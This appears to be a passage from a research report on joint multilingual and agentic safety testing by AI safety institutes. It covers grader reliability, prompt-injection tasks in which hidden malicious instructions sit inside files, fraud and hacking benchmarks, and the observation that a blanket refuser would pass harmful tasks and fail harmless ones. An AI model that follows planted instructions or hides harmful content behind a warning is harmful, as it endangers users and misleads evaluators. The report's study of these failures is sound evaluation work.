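Some differences came from the translations. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for copying, so the two versions didn't test the same thing. Another prompt concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poems. Canada's reviewers pointed out that this copyright had expired there in 2016, which made the request harmless under Canadian law.

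Reviewers also disagreed about similar answers. When asked how a fictional agent had disabled copyright protection, a model gave much the same reply in English and French. The English reviewer thought the reply was too vague to help a criminal, but the French reviewer didn't. Such cases were a minority, since more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from differences in what the models wrote. But most languages had few reviewers, and Telugu had only one, so one person's strictness could change a country's score.

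### What automatic graders missed

The institutes wanted to know whether a language model could replace the human reviewers. The model's grades differed from the reviewers' more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, with a high of 18.9% in Japanese.

A grader can have a serious weakness even if it rarely disagrees with human reviewers. Japan's reviewers rejected 81 of 400 answers that one model gave to a set of harmful prompts. The grader rejected 41 of those 81 and no others, so it agreed with the reviewers about whether an answer was acceptable 90% of the time but missed about half of the unacceptable ones. For the second model, it missed 19 of 30 unacceptable answers.

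Japan's institute saw promise in the grader as a screening tool because it had raised no false alarms. That assessment is generous, because a tool that screens for danger should above all miss very little. The results support using the grader to find some bad answers quickly, but not to conclude that a model is safe.

The grader's most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. Japan's reviewers could see the grader's verdicts while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. In the third exercise, the organisers kept the verdicts off the main marking sheet.

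Agents were harder to grade. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that one grader's judgments differed from people's in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23% to 41%. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the graders classified the request as harmless. The tasks and models differed from those of the second exercise, so the figures don't show exactly how much of the increase in disagreement was due to agents.

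### When a failure looks like safety

The third exercise used three kinds of task. In some, the agent received a harmful instruction and passed by refusing it. In others, the work was harmless, but something the agent had to read, such as a file, contained a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were harmless requests that a careless agent might handle badly, such as posting a list of messages that included a password.

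The two agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. France's institute pointed out that these figures are hard to interpret because passing means something different in each kind of task. An agent that refused everything would pass every task with a harmful request and fail those with harmless ones.

Canada's analysis of the Farsi results also found that one agent seemed safer in Farsi than in English when it handled sensitive information. But both agents often failed to operate their tools in Farsi, and the analysts concluded that the agents were less able to carry out the attackers' instructions, not more careful. They expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved. A government that relied on the score alone would have mistaken this weakness for safety.

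### Settings and transcripts in the hacking tests

In the hacking strand, the institutes changed one setting at a time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, lowered Model E's performance but hardly affected Model F's. On one benchmark, raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 made Model E try far more varied actions, but its average score fell by about 39%. Model F's other settings kept it to more likely words, which may be why the change had little effect. The exercise's closing summary attributes the decline to Model F, but the detailed results show it in Model E.

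Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E reached the lower limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but the transcripts showed that it was repeating itself. A tester who saw only the 81% figure might have blamed the limit for the failures. AISI has since found that newer models do need high limits, so testers should check the effect of the limit on each generation of models.

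Reading transcripts also exposed faults in the puzzles. The instructions for one referred to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle required a file from the internet that the test computer couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such technical problems in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. The models could often have worked around these problems, so faults in the test don't fully account for all of these failures.

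Results also varied between attempts. On the easier benchmark, Model E had mixed results across its ten attempts on 39 of the 79 puzzles, solving them in some attempts but not in others, and Model F did so on 45. This supports the Princeton researchers' call for repeated runs. The uncertainty shrank little after about five attempts, which gives testers a rough idea of how many to run.

### Why this testing counts as research

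The institutes ran ordinary tests on particular models but drew general conclusions about how to test. They chose the questions themselves and published the answers, and no developer was waiting for the results. The second exercise's report doesn't show which model earned which score, and the third's doesn't name the models, so readers couldn't have used either report to choose between products.

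Translating prompts and marking thousands of answers is routine work, but the OECD's rule counts routine work as research when it serves a research project. The exercises have a weaker claim to novelty, because experienced testers already knew that settings affect scores and that automatic graders make mistakes. The exercises added measurements of these effects in languages that most evaluators neglect, and examples of institutes tracing their disagreements to a cause. Because they tested so few models, the exact percentages won't apply to later ones.

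### Whether countries should specialise

The network could go further and let some countries concentrate on research while others test. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) advised the network to choose work that suits its members' skills and benefits from collaboration. This could save a lot of duplicated effort. AISI spent five months on its Zero Energy cyber range, and it makes little sense for ten institutes to each build one. A country with strong universities but no access to unreleased models could work on better methods and leave pre-release testing to others.

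Secrecy is the main obstacle to joint testing. Researchers need transcripts to find out why a test went wrong, but a tester may have promised the developer not to share them. The network has mostly avoided this problem by testing open models, so its exercises are weak evidence that members could share work on unreleased ones. Britain and Canada's plan to exchange sensitive reports through the Five Eyes leaves out six of the network's ten members.

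Access is also unequal within the exercises. Adan and colleagues found that Singapore and the United Kingdom led parts of all three and ran models each time, while neither Canada nor Kenya had a documented role in running them. For the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten tasks about fraud, and Singapore ran them on its own platform and set the scoring rules. The automatic graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenya's reviewers were well placed to notice the faults. However, they had little control over the graders.

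The published records don't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted these roles. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead part of the exercise. This would be fairly easy with open models, but the developer of an unreleased model would have to approve access for each additional institute.

Some institutes run the models, while others supply languages, tasks and analysis. So far there is little sign of a split between research and testing, and Singapore and the United Kingdom do both. The clearest move towards specialisation is an early-stage plan to combine Canadian research with British testing.

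A strict division would also remove a useful check. Singapore's mathematics score looked plausible until two other institutes ran the same test. Countries could still avoid most of the duplicate work by having one institute run a test in full and a second repeat a sample. A sample of 100 mathematics problems would have included about six that Singapore's software marked wrong and the American software marked right, enough to prompt someone to read the transcripts.
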